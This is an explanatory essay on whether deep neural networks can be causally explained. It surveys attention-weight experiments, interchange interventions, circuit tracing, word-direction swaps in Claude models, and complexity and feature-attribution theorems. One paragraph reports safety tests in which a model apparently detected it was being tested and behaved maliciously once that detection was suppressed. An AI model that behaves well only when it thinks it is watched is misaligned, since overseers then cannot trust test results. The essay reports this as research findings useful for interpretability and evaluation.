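Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted attention weights instead of rearranging them. They trained networks to sort questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten possible labels. To delete a weight, they set it to 0, scaled up the others to add up to 1 again, and reran the last layer. In one family of networks, the label stayed the same in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, whether they deleted the largest weight or a random one.

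They then deleted the attention weights one at a time, from largest to smallest, until the label changed. If attention ranked importance well, a few deletions should have been enough. But in some of their tests, at least half of the texts kept their label until all or nearly all the weights were gone. Deleting in order of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight, often changed the label sooner. In every network whose words carried information from their neighbours, the gradient order needed fewer deletions on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks whose words did not carry this information, labels changed after far fewer deletions, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This fits the pattern Jain and Wallace found.

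Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that a network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, so weights that someone inserts by hand, separately for each text, are not weights that any trained network would produce. They also thought Jain and Wallace were asking for too much, because attention might provide an explanation without providing the only one.

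"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether the networks need attention at all, by forcing all the attention weights to be equal and measuring F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1. On the task of telling world news from business news, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is no surprise that shuffling the weights made little difference there. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

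Next they took the attention weights from a trained network and gave them to a much simpler network that saw each word in isolation. They compared these with equal weights, weights that the simple network learned for itself, and weights from an "adversary", a complete network trained to copy the original's predictions while using different attention. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores with each set of weights.

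| Where the weights came from | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than any others on three of the four tasks, and on anaemia they were almost level with the adversary's. They therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, which arbitrary weights would not. This does not show that the original network's output depends on its weights, and on that question the adversaries' results support Jain and Wallace. One adversary for film reviews used attention at a distance of 0.615 from the original, near the maximum, and still scored 0.905 against the original's 0.902. Wiegreffe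 and Pinter accept that such alternatives exist, though they think the earlier search exaggerated how easily the weights can change.

Later work questioned the adversary test as well. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that an adversary has to repeat even the original model's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention in question answering and sentence inference. Attention may be more tightly connected to the output in those tasks, or the training method may not work on them.

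Modern language networks contain many small attention layers, called heads, that work in parallel, and researchers have tested these by deletion too. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads of a network called BERT in turn and found that most contributed very little. But a head can matter even when removing it alone has little effect, because another head may do the same job. Suppose the small "exclusive or" network had a second copy of h2, and the output unit subtracted twice the larger of the two copies. With both inputs on, setting either copy to 0 would leave the output at 0, so a researcher who deleted the copies one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Setting both copies to 0 would raise the output to 2.

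### Swapping a value between two runs

Deletion tests whether a part matters, but not what it does. An interchange intervention can test a claim about what a part does, because it replaces an internal value with one from another run and checks for a specific result. The claim to test about the "exclusive or" network is that h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 registers whether both are on, and the output is the count minus twice the value of h2. The test has five steps:

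1. Run the network on the base input (1,1). This gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0.
2. Run it on the source input (1,0) and record h2, which is 0.
3. Run it on (1,1) again, but overwrite h2 with the recorded 0 and leave h1 at 2.
4. Read the output, which is now 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.
5. Make the same replacement in the claim. The count is still 2, "both on" now has the value 0 that it has for (1,0), and the predicted output is 2.

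No combination of on and off inputs makes this network output 2, so nobody could have found the prediction in the table of its ordinary outputs.

The test can also tell apart explanations that agree on every ordinary input. A rival explanation says that h1 registers whether at least one input is on, h2 registers whether both are, and the output is the first of these minus the second. It is right about all four inputs, since it gives 0 − 0, 1 − 0, 1 − 0 and 1 − 1. But its predictions fail when values are swapped:

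| Base input | h2 taken from | Network's output | "Count minus twice both-on" | "At least one minus both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0,0) | (1,1) | −2 | −2 | −1 |

An explanation that passes every such test is a causal abstraction of the network. A researcher writes the explanation as a small causal model, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and specifies how to translate the network's values into the model's, for instance that h2 = 1 means "both on". The small model is a causal abstraction if, for every choice of base and source inputs, swapping a variable in the model has the same effect as swapping the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory and offers it as a foundation for research into the mechanisms of networks.

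Most explanations pass only some of the tests, so researchers report a score:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps on which the network and the model agree ÷ all swaps tried

The small network has two hidden units, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The counting explanation is right about all 32, so it scores 100%. The rival is wrong about 12 and scores 62.5%, although both are right about every ordinary input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar network that classifies all four of its inputs correctly but matches the intended causal model on only 81.25% of swaps. Training the network on the swaps themselves raised its score to 100% without changing its ordinary outputs. This is useful for building a network, but it changes the network and so doesn't explain the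 original one.

A perfect score covers only the inputs tested, and the counting explanation can still fail when an input is between 0 and 1. A hospital faces this problem on a larger scale when it wants to use a network on a new group of patients, because an explanation that passed every swap among the old patients' records may fail on records unlike them.

### From small networks to large ones

In a large network, the hard part is choosing what to swap. In a post, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab call the number of possible matches between a causal model and a network astronomically large, since a variable could correspond to part of a layer or to any group of units. They narrow the search with methods that need less computation, such as ruling out units that contribute nothing to the output. Searching so many candidates can also produce a good match by chance, so the match should be scored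 on inputs not used in the search. Proofs that several explanations can fit the same network make this concern more serious.

A variable may also be spread over several units, with each unit carrying part of several variables. Suppose the small network stored u = h1 + h2 and v = h1 − h2 instead of h1 and h2. With both inputs on, u is 3 and v is 1. Neither unit alone registers "both on", so replacing u or v would not test that claim. But a researcher can recover h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 from u and v, replace h2 with 0, and convert back to u = 2 and v = 2. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) does this with a rotation of the network's activations, the values its units have for a given input.

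The same paper warns that perfect causal abstractions are unlikely in networks trained on complex real tasks. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly uses interchange intervention accuracy to measure how faithful an explanation is. Rudin's complaint about imitations that are only mostly right applies to explanations that score below 100%. Such a score is still better evidence than the same level of agreement on outputs, because the explanation has to be right about how the network produces its output as well as what the output is. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, also points out that an explanation is faithful only relative to a particular match between its variables and parts of the network, so a researcher who reports a score without specifying that match has given an incomplete explanation.

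### Tracing circuits in language models

Interchange interventions start from an existing claim. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that helps to find such claims. *Circuit Tracing* describes how they build a "replacement model" by swapping certain blocks of the original network, called multi-layer perceptrons, for an easier-to-read component trained to approximate what those blocks compute. For a particular prompt (the text that a user gives the model), they then trace which parts of the replacement model influenced which others on the way to the output, and draw the result as an "attribution graph". They first tried this on simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

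An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. It is therefore a post hoc explanation, but a better one than an explanation that copies only the outputs, because the replacement model has to match the network block by block. The replacement model keeps the original attention layers, so it doesn't make them any easier to interpret. Each graph covers one prompt, and the graph for another may look quite different.

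Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that these graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they highlighted are successes. The estimate depends on what the researchers found satisfying, so it isn't comparable with an interchange intervention accuracy of 25%. Still, a bank or hospital that needed an explanation for each decision could not rely on a method that usually fails to give a satisfying one.

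A sparse autoencoder, which addresses a closely related problem, is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a meaning people can recognise. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had built detectors for harmful requests using these features, and that they did worse than a simple detector using the raw activations, especially on requests unlike those in the training data. The test measured usefulness for detection, so it doesn't show that the features have no causal role. But if the network stored its information about harmful requests in a few of these features, a detector using them should not have been at such a disadvantage.

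### Replacing "spider" with "ant"

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of a model's activity that are connected to words it could say. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in each layer's activations would affect the chance of the model producing that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the result over a thousand texts so that it would reflect the word in general and not its use in one sentence. This gave them a direction for each word in each layer, meaning a pattern of change across all of that layer's activations.

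One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was strongly active in the middle layers. The researchers measured how far the activations pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions. When they exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered 6.

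The direction for "spider" could already contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap may have changed the answer directly without touching any intermediate step. To check, the researchers compared swapping the animal with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the animal worked earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, as one would expect if the model first computes the animal and then uses it to get the number.

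They repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the expected answer in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested whether the same swap works for different questions. After they replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, it gave China's capital, language and continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may handle small numbers differently, or that the directions for number words may not capture how it represents them.

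The successful swaps are causal explanations by Woodward's standard, because they answer the question of what the model would have output if its intermediate result had been "ant". The explanation is also short enough for anyone to follow. This is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can find a pattern of counterfactual dependence in a deep network. But the explanation is shallow, since it doesn't show how the model gets from the web to the spider or from the spider to the number 8. The swap also failed to produce the predicted answer for at least 30% of the prompts.

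Another experiment shows why reading a network's activations is not enough. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside it. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active about equally often in both tasks. Someone who only looked at the activations would probably have concluded that it mattered equally in both, a mistake researchers had also made with attention weights.

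Some information does not appear in these directions. When the model continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, although no number words were active and swapping them had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words became active. In one case, a swap from forties to sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

The word directions therefore explain only part of what the model does. They account for at most 10% of the variation in its activations, but they have a disproportionate effect. In a test on 90 prompts, the researchers split the model's representation of an intermediate concept into a part made of word directions and a larger remainder. Swapping the word part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the remainder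 from reactivating the word part.

The method is also limited to concepts that correspond to single words or word fragments in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. A routine decision, such as sorting a loan application into "approve" or "refuse", might well resemble the line breaks more than the question about the spider, and then these directions would not explain it.

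The experiments also bear on how far to trust a model's behaviour in tests. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model, apparently because it had detected the test. When the researchers suppressed these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had behaved well before. Its good behaviour in those cases depended partly on detecting the test, so passed tests would be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

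Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, whose weights it has not released. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory of the human brain from which the paper takes the term "global workspace". But expert comments do not replicate the experiments, and expertise on the brain is of limited help in judging whether a swap was done properly. Other researchers can at least try the method on the website Neuronpedia, which offers word readings for openly available models.

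### States that a network never enters

All of these experiments face the objection that a network's behaviour in a state that no input can produce may tell us nothing about how it works normally. For example, when the small network gave the output 2, h1 was 2 and h2 was 0, but no combination of on and off inputs produces those two values together.

The worry is reasonable, because training shapes a network's responses only to the states that occur during training. Suppose the small network had one more unit, z = max(0, h1 − h2 − 1), and the output were h1 − 2 × h2 − 5 × z. For all four inputs, h1 − h2 is at most 1, so z is 0 and the network behaves as before. After the swap, h1 − h2 is 2, z becomes 1 and the output is −3. The counting explanation predicted 2, so it would fail the test even though it correctly describes every state the network enters by itself.

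Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about weights inserted by hand is a version of this objection, and Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. Researchers have tried to keep their interventions closer to normal. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after each deletion because otherwise the last layer would have received smaller values than any it received in training. Others replace a deleted head's output with its average over many texts instead of 0, which Kadem and Zheng consider a partial solution. An interchange intervention goes further by using a value that the network produced on another input, but the combination of that value with the others may still be new, as it was in the small network.

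Wiegreffe and Pinter avoid the problem completely by training an adversarial network that computes different attention weights itself. Because this adversary is a different network, its behaviour shows that some network can make the same predictions with other weights, but not what the original would have done with them.

Part of the objection also rests on a confusion about what an explanation is for. An engineer who plans to edit the network needs to know about z because her edit might activate it, so the failed prediction is a useful warning to her. A loan applicant wants to know how a different application would have changed the output, and z is irrelevant to that as long as no application can activate it. In Woodward's terms, the counting explanation is invariant under changes to the inputs but not under every change to the hidden units. An explanation can be good within such limits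 if whoever gives it states them.

The objection is much weaker against swaps that succeed. Damage to a network could produce almost any output, including nonsense, so it would be a strange coincidence if damage made a model answer 6 when the researchers had put in "ant", and also give the right capital, language and continent for China. The simplest explanation is that the later layers received the new value and processed it as usual.

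Failed swaps are harder to interpret. When a swap doesn't produce the predicted answer, the explanation may be wrong, the model may have computed the answer by a second route that the researchers didn't change, or the swap may have put the model in a state where it no longer works normally. The success rates of 54% to 70% could therefore understate how often these models rely on the intermediate step. A researcher could test this by repeating the failed swaps with source inputs closer to the base input and checking whether the predictions then hold.

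## Mathematical limits on finding a causal account

Experiments on particular networks can't settle whether a method for finding explanations would work on other networks, or whether a rival explanation would have passed the same tests. Computer scientists have proved theorems about both questions, and about how reliable some common post hoc explanations are. Most of the theorems that seem to support Grimsley's claim are narrower than the claim itself, which is that nobody can explain deep networks causally.

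### The cost of answering a question about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of model by how much computing it takes to answer questions about their decisions. They consider models whose inputs are all yes/no features and whose output is yes or no. One of their questions is what a refused loan applicant might ask: would changing at most k features have reversed the decision? In symbols, for a model M and an applicant x, is there a y such that

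d(x, y) ≤ k and M(y) ≠ M(x)

where d(x, y) is the number of features on which x and y differ?

A computer can answer quickly for a linear model, which adds up points for the features and compares the total with a threshold. The computer ranks the features by how far changing each one would move the total in the right direction, changes the top k, and checks the result. It can also answer quickly for decision trees. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

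For networks, the question is NP-complete. This means anyone can quickly check a proposed set of changes, but a quick method that always found one would also solve many other problems that have no known quick method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof works because networks can compute logical operations. The unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is h2 in the small "exclusive or" network, computes "x1 and x2". Any logical formula can therefore be turned into a network, so a network can encode a hard problem. Barceló and colleagues use a problem about graphs. Suppose a town wants a guard on at least one end of every street, using as few guards as possible. We can build a network with one input per junction, which is on if the junction has a guard, and an output that is 1 when every street is guarded. With all inputs off, the output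 is 0, and the smallest number of changes that turns it to 1 is the smallest number of guards. A fast method for answering the applicant's question for every network would therefore also solve the guard problem quickly for every town, and the guard problem is NP-complete.

The table gives their results for four questions.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
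| Would changing at most k features reverse it? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it, whatever the others are? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| Do any k features or fewer guarantee it? | NP-complete | quick | Σ₂-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a "yes"? | quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to prove that none exists. Computer scientists believe Σ₂-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still.

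Every question is at least as hard to answer for networks as for the other models, which fits the common view that networks are harder to interpret. But finding the shortest guarantee is NP-complete even for a decision tree, and nobody concludes that decision trees have no causal explanation. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

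NP-completeness also concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is usually believed, no quick method succeeds on every network, including networks built to encode a puzzle. A quick method could still succeed on every network that lenders train. Barceló and colleagues describe their focus on the worst case as a limitation. An applicant usually wants to hear about small changes, and a computer can find those by trying them all. With 100 features, there are only 166,750 ways to change one, two or three of them.

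*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that a computer can quickly answer the simplest question, whether a single feature is necessary for a given decision, even for a large network. The computer only has to run the network once with the feature on and once with it off.

Guarantees require much more computation. A claim that five of the 100 features guarantee a refusal must hold for all of the roughly 4 × 10^28 combinations of values that the other 95 can take, and any one of them might be an exception. Such a guarantee is a statement of invariance, because the output must stay the same however the other features change. Heavy computation is therefore mainly a problem for explanations that are deep in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense. Shallow ones, which cover a few changes to one application, often require little.

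Barceló and colleagues also prove that extra layers make the search for small changes harder. For example, the search is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, if the weights don't have too many digits and another widely held but unproven assumption about complexity is true. But all the results in the table hold even for networks with only a few layers, so a lender can't avoid them by using a shallow network.

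### The cost of finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask similar questions about the inside of a network. A "sufficient circuit" is a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when the other units are removed. In one version of the problem, a researcher has a network M, an input x and a size limit u, and wants a circuit C such that

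|C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x)

where |C| is the number of units in the circuit. In a harder version, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many circuit problems are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, by converting known hard problems into them. Limiting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty. In many cases, it also doesn't help to accept a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of units, or a method that is right only with high probability.

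They defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know little about which networks are easy to analyse. They also think experiments suggest the real problems are at least this hard, because existing methods often find circuits that disagree with one another or don't match the network's behaviour. But these failures could also occur because the methods are crude. Some searches have succeeded. OpenAI researchers, for example, found a circuit that detects curves. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out only a fast method that always works.

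Less ambitious questions are easier to answer. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit "quasi-minimal" if it has at least one known unit without which it fails. To find one in a network of 1,000 units, a researcher puts the units in some order and tests whether the first 500 reproduce the output. If they do, she tests the first 250, and if not, the first 750. She keeps halving the range, and after about ten tests she has a circuit that works but fails without its last unit. This takes far fewer tests than trying all 2^1000 sets of units, though her circuit may still contain hundreds of units that contribute nothing.

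A researcher can get a better circuit by testing more. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that if she keeps removing units one at a time for as long as the output stays intact, she ends with a circuit from which no single unit can be removed without changing the output. With 1,000 units, this can take up to about a million tests, and she might still be able to remove two units together without changing the output.

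They also deal with a weakness of most tests of circuits, which is that researchers compare the circuit with the network only on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require agreement throughout a continuous region Z around the chosen inputs:

‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is the largest difference the researcher will accept. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, to show that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. On standard image-recognition networks their method found circuits with this guarantee, whereas even tiny changes to the input were enough to make circuits found by sampling disagree with the network.

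This guarantee is close to Hitchcock and Woodward's requirement that an explanation hold throughout a neighbourhood of the actual values. Checking such a guarantee is one of the problems that are hard in the worst case, so a successful check is a reason not to read too much into the hardness results. But the networks in this work are far smaller than modern language models, and a guarantee about one neighbourhood gives little assurance about an unusual patient or applicant outside it. Verifying a circuit also doesn't show what its units do, so a researcher still has to interpret it.

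### Two accounts that pass every test

If several explanations fit a network equally well, passing a test is weaker evidence for any one of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) credits Méloux and colleagues with showing that researchers can align many different algorithms with the same network.

The "exclusive or" network shows how this can happen. On the counting explanation, the output is the count minus twice "both on". On its rival, which failed 12 of the 32 swaps, it is "at least one on" minus "both on". But suppose a user sees only a label, which is 1 if the output is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, as a loan applicant sees only "approved" or "refused". Every swap gives one of six combinations of h1 and h2:

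| h1 | h2 | Network's output | Counting explanation | Rival explanation | Label from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations now score 100%, and no further swaps between on/off inputs could distinguish them. When the researcher compares exact outputs, only the counting explanation still fits. Researchers often score swaps by the label alone, as Sutter and colleagues do. Comparing the numbers behind the label would rule out some competing explanations with almost no extra work.

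The two explanations don't really contradict each other, since anyone who knows the count also knows whether at least one input is on. The rival explanation is a coarser description of the same process. It would be good enough for someone who only sees the label, but would mislead an engineer using the output in a further calculation.

Hadad and colleagues give a more troublesome example, with two inputs, x1 and x2, and six units. v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 both copy x1, v4 and v5 both compute the "exclusive or" of the two inputs, and v6 is always 0. The output is 1 when an odd number of units are on. Since v2 and v3 always match, as do v4 and v5, neither pair affects whether that number is odd, so the output always equals x2.

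A researcher looking for a sufficient circuit could report v1 alone, since it already equals x2. She could also report v2 and v4 together, because x2 can be recovered from x1 and the exclusive or of x1 and x2. Neither circuit works with fewer units, and they share none. If she prefers the smallest circuit, she will choose v1 and say that the network simply copies x2. But in the complete network, switching any one of the six units reverses the output. A sufficient circuit shows which units could produce the output on their own, not which units it depends on when the whole network is running. Woodward's account concerns dependence, so by that account her report would omit most of the causes.

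One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. If two accounts give the same answers to all the what-if questions that a hospital or lender will ever ask, choosing between them may not matter. This seems right as long as someone has checked that they do agree on those questions, and has not just assumed it because both passed the same tests. (That many different models can predict equally well is a separate matter, because here the model is fixed and only the accounts of it vary.)

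### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

Researchers usually look for a variable that is spread over several units with a rotation or another linear map, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations. Finding some information may require a more complicated map, but Sutter and colleagues prove that the test becomes uninformative if any map is allowed.

Their theorem concerns an algorithm A and a network N that solve the same task. It states that there is an invertible map φ, which translates each layer's activations into new variables, such that

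N(x, swap from x′ through φ) = A(x, same swap from x′)

for every base input x and source input x′, and likewise when several variables are swapped. In other words, A is a causal abstraction of N, whatever A is. The theorem requires that:

- the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- for every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output
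- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task

These conditions suggest that φ can produce the match by acting as a lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations in a layer, so φ can recover the input from them and look up the values the algorithm's variables would have. After the swap, φ works in reverse, selecting activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The match then comes entirely from φ, so we learn nothing from it about how the network normally computes.

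The small "exclusive or" network does not meet the condition that different inputs give different hidden values. Both (1,0) and (0,1) give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the hidden units contain no information about which input was on. An explanation with one variable for "x1 is on and x2 is off" and another for "x2 is on and x1 is off" gives the right output for every input, but no map, however complicated, can recover these variables from the hidden units. Discarding information therefore rules out some explanations. Large language models may discard very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the condition before training if one ignores rounding.

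A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the researchers ran experiments. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and it must name the recipient. The researchers tried to match an algorithm for this task to models with 31 million to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second.

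Only the two larger models tested learned the task. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched models of every size, including those that could not do the task. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the map must have learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as that model got better at the task.

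The results on a small network were less extreme. The network had to say whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. When the network had random weights, complicated maps scored over 80% on an algorithm that checks each pair separately. But even complicated maps scored only about 50% on an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they used. The claim that maps can fit any algorithm therefore holds in principle, but less fully for the maps that researchers can train.

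In a further experiment, the score dropped to a low level when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. A map that has only memorised how to produce the right answers fails on new material, so researchers should test an explanation on inputs that differ in kind from those used to find it. They can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the explanation scores just as well there, the score is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

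Restricting the search to linear maps also avoids the theorem, but Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, which a linear search would miss. They call this the "non-linear representation dilemma" and see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the computation itself.

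This affects some of the experimental evidence more than the rest. The experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude did not use a map trained to make the swap succeed, so no map could have learned the answer. A high score from a map trained on thousands of swaps deserves more suspicion, especially when the report gives no results for the explanation on unfamiliar inputs.

### Scores for input features

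Many post hoc explanations take the form of a score for each input feature, such as +3 for income and −2 for debts. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study scoring methods with two properties. A method is "complete" if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some baseline:

score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₚ = M(x) − average of M over the baseline

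It is "linear" if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its effect were the whole model. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties, and users often regard these properties as reasons to trust the methods.

Suppose two lenders' models use only the number of credit cards an applicant has, and the baseline is an applicant with none:

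| Credit cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Output of model B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Models A and B both output 5 for an applicant with three cards and 2 for the baseline. The number of cards is the only feature, so completeness forces its score to be 5 − 2 = 3 in both cases. But a fourth card would raise her output to 6 under model A and lower it to 4 under model B, so she cannot tell from the score whether another card would raise or lower her output.

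The theorem generalises this. A user sees only the scores and has to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near a given case, for example that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Call her worst-case chance of being right the sensitivity when one claim is true and the specificity when the other is. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for every complete and linear method and every way of interpreting its scores. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than a coin. The proof uses the same trick as the credit cards. The scores depend on the baseline, which usually lies far from the case in question, so one can alter a model far away until the score takes any desired value, without touching its behaviour nearby. This requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to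 allow the alteration, and ordinary networks are flexible enough.

Like the hardness results, this theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing when used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Some simpler methods, such as the gradient, did better on simple tables, but they were also close to guessing on images. These experiments make the theorem a more serious practical warning than a theorem about puzzles hidden in networks.

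Some users have drawn the conclusions that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took scores near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. A score near zero does not guarantee this, because a model's output can respond strongly to a feature whose score is zero.

The solution is to test the model directly. The applicant with three cards can learn how a fourth would affect the model's output if the lender runs the model again with four. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing once a user has decided exactly what she wants to know. Each test is an intervention in Woodward's sense, so the theorem counts against certain summaries of a model's behaviour but not against causal explanation.

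*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a related theorem for very simple functions. Scores for individual features can fail even when there is only one group of correlated features, but scores for groups of features can succeed where individual scores fail. Here too, choosing the right variables removes a difficulty that looked like a limit on explanation itself.

### Networks that have no deep explanation

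These theorems all assume that a network's output depends on its input in a definite way, so none of them supports the claim that a network has no pattern of counterfactual dependence. The results on uniqueness, non-linear maps and feature scores show that researchers need further assumptions or tests before they can trust an explanation. The hardness results come closer to supporting Grimsley's conclusion. They give a reason to expect that no general method will find short, deep explanations efficiently, though they do not show that no such explanations exist.

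A simple count shows that some networks have no short, complete description. If 20 yes/no features describe each applicant, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible applicants. A model can approve or refuse each of them, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible models, a number with more than 315,000 digits. The number of descriptions of up to 1,000 characters, using an alphabet of 100 characters, has only about 2,000 digits. Nearly all the possible models therefore have no complete description that fits in 1,000 characters. A network can implement any of these models, because networks can imitate any logical formula.

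Even these models have shallow explanations. If a lender had tossed a coin to decide the outcome for each possible application, a refused applicant could expect about ten of the 20 possible single changes to her application to get her approved. One of them might be having a landline. It would then be true that she would have been approved with a landline, and this explanation would be causal by Woodward's standard. But she could not infer from it how a landline would affect the decision if anything else in her application were different, and no short statement could cover all those cases. A network can lack a deep causal explanation in this sense.

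A network trained on real loans is unlikely to be this irregular. A model with random outputs would be useless for predicting which new applicants will repay, so a network that predicts repayment well must have learned some regularities in the data. The count does not show how many it has learned, or whether a person could follow them.

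## Why a simple model can match a complex one

If a network trained on loans has learned only a few regularities, a short rule list or a points table might capture them too. Many engineers have assumed that a user has to give up accuracy to get a model people can follow. A chart in a 2016 call for research proposals on explainable AI from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, helped make this trade-off look like a law. It plotted types of model by performance and explainability, and the better performers scored lower on explainability.

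Rudin objects that the chart, whose axes have no units, was not based on data. Someone could produce a similar chart by comparing CART, a decision-tree program from 1984, with a deep network from 2018, or by removing parts of a complex model until it predicted badly. Neither would show that interpretable models are generally less accurate.

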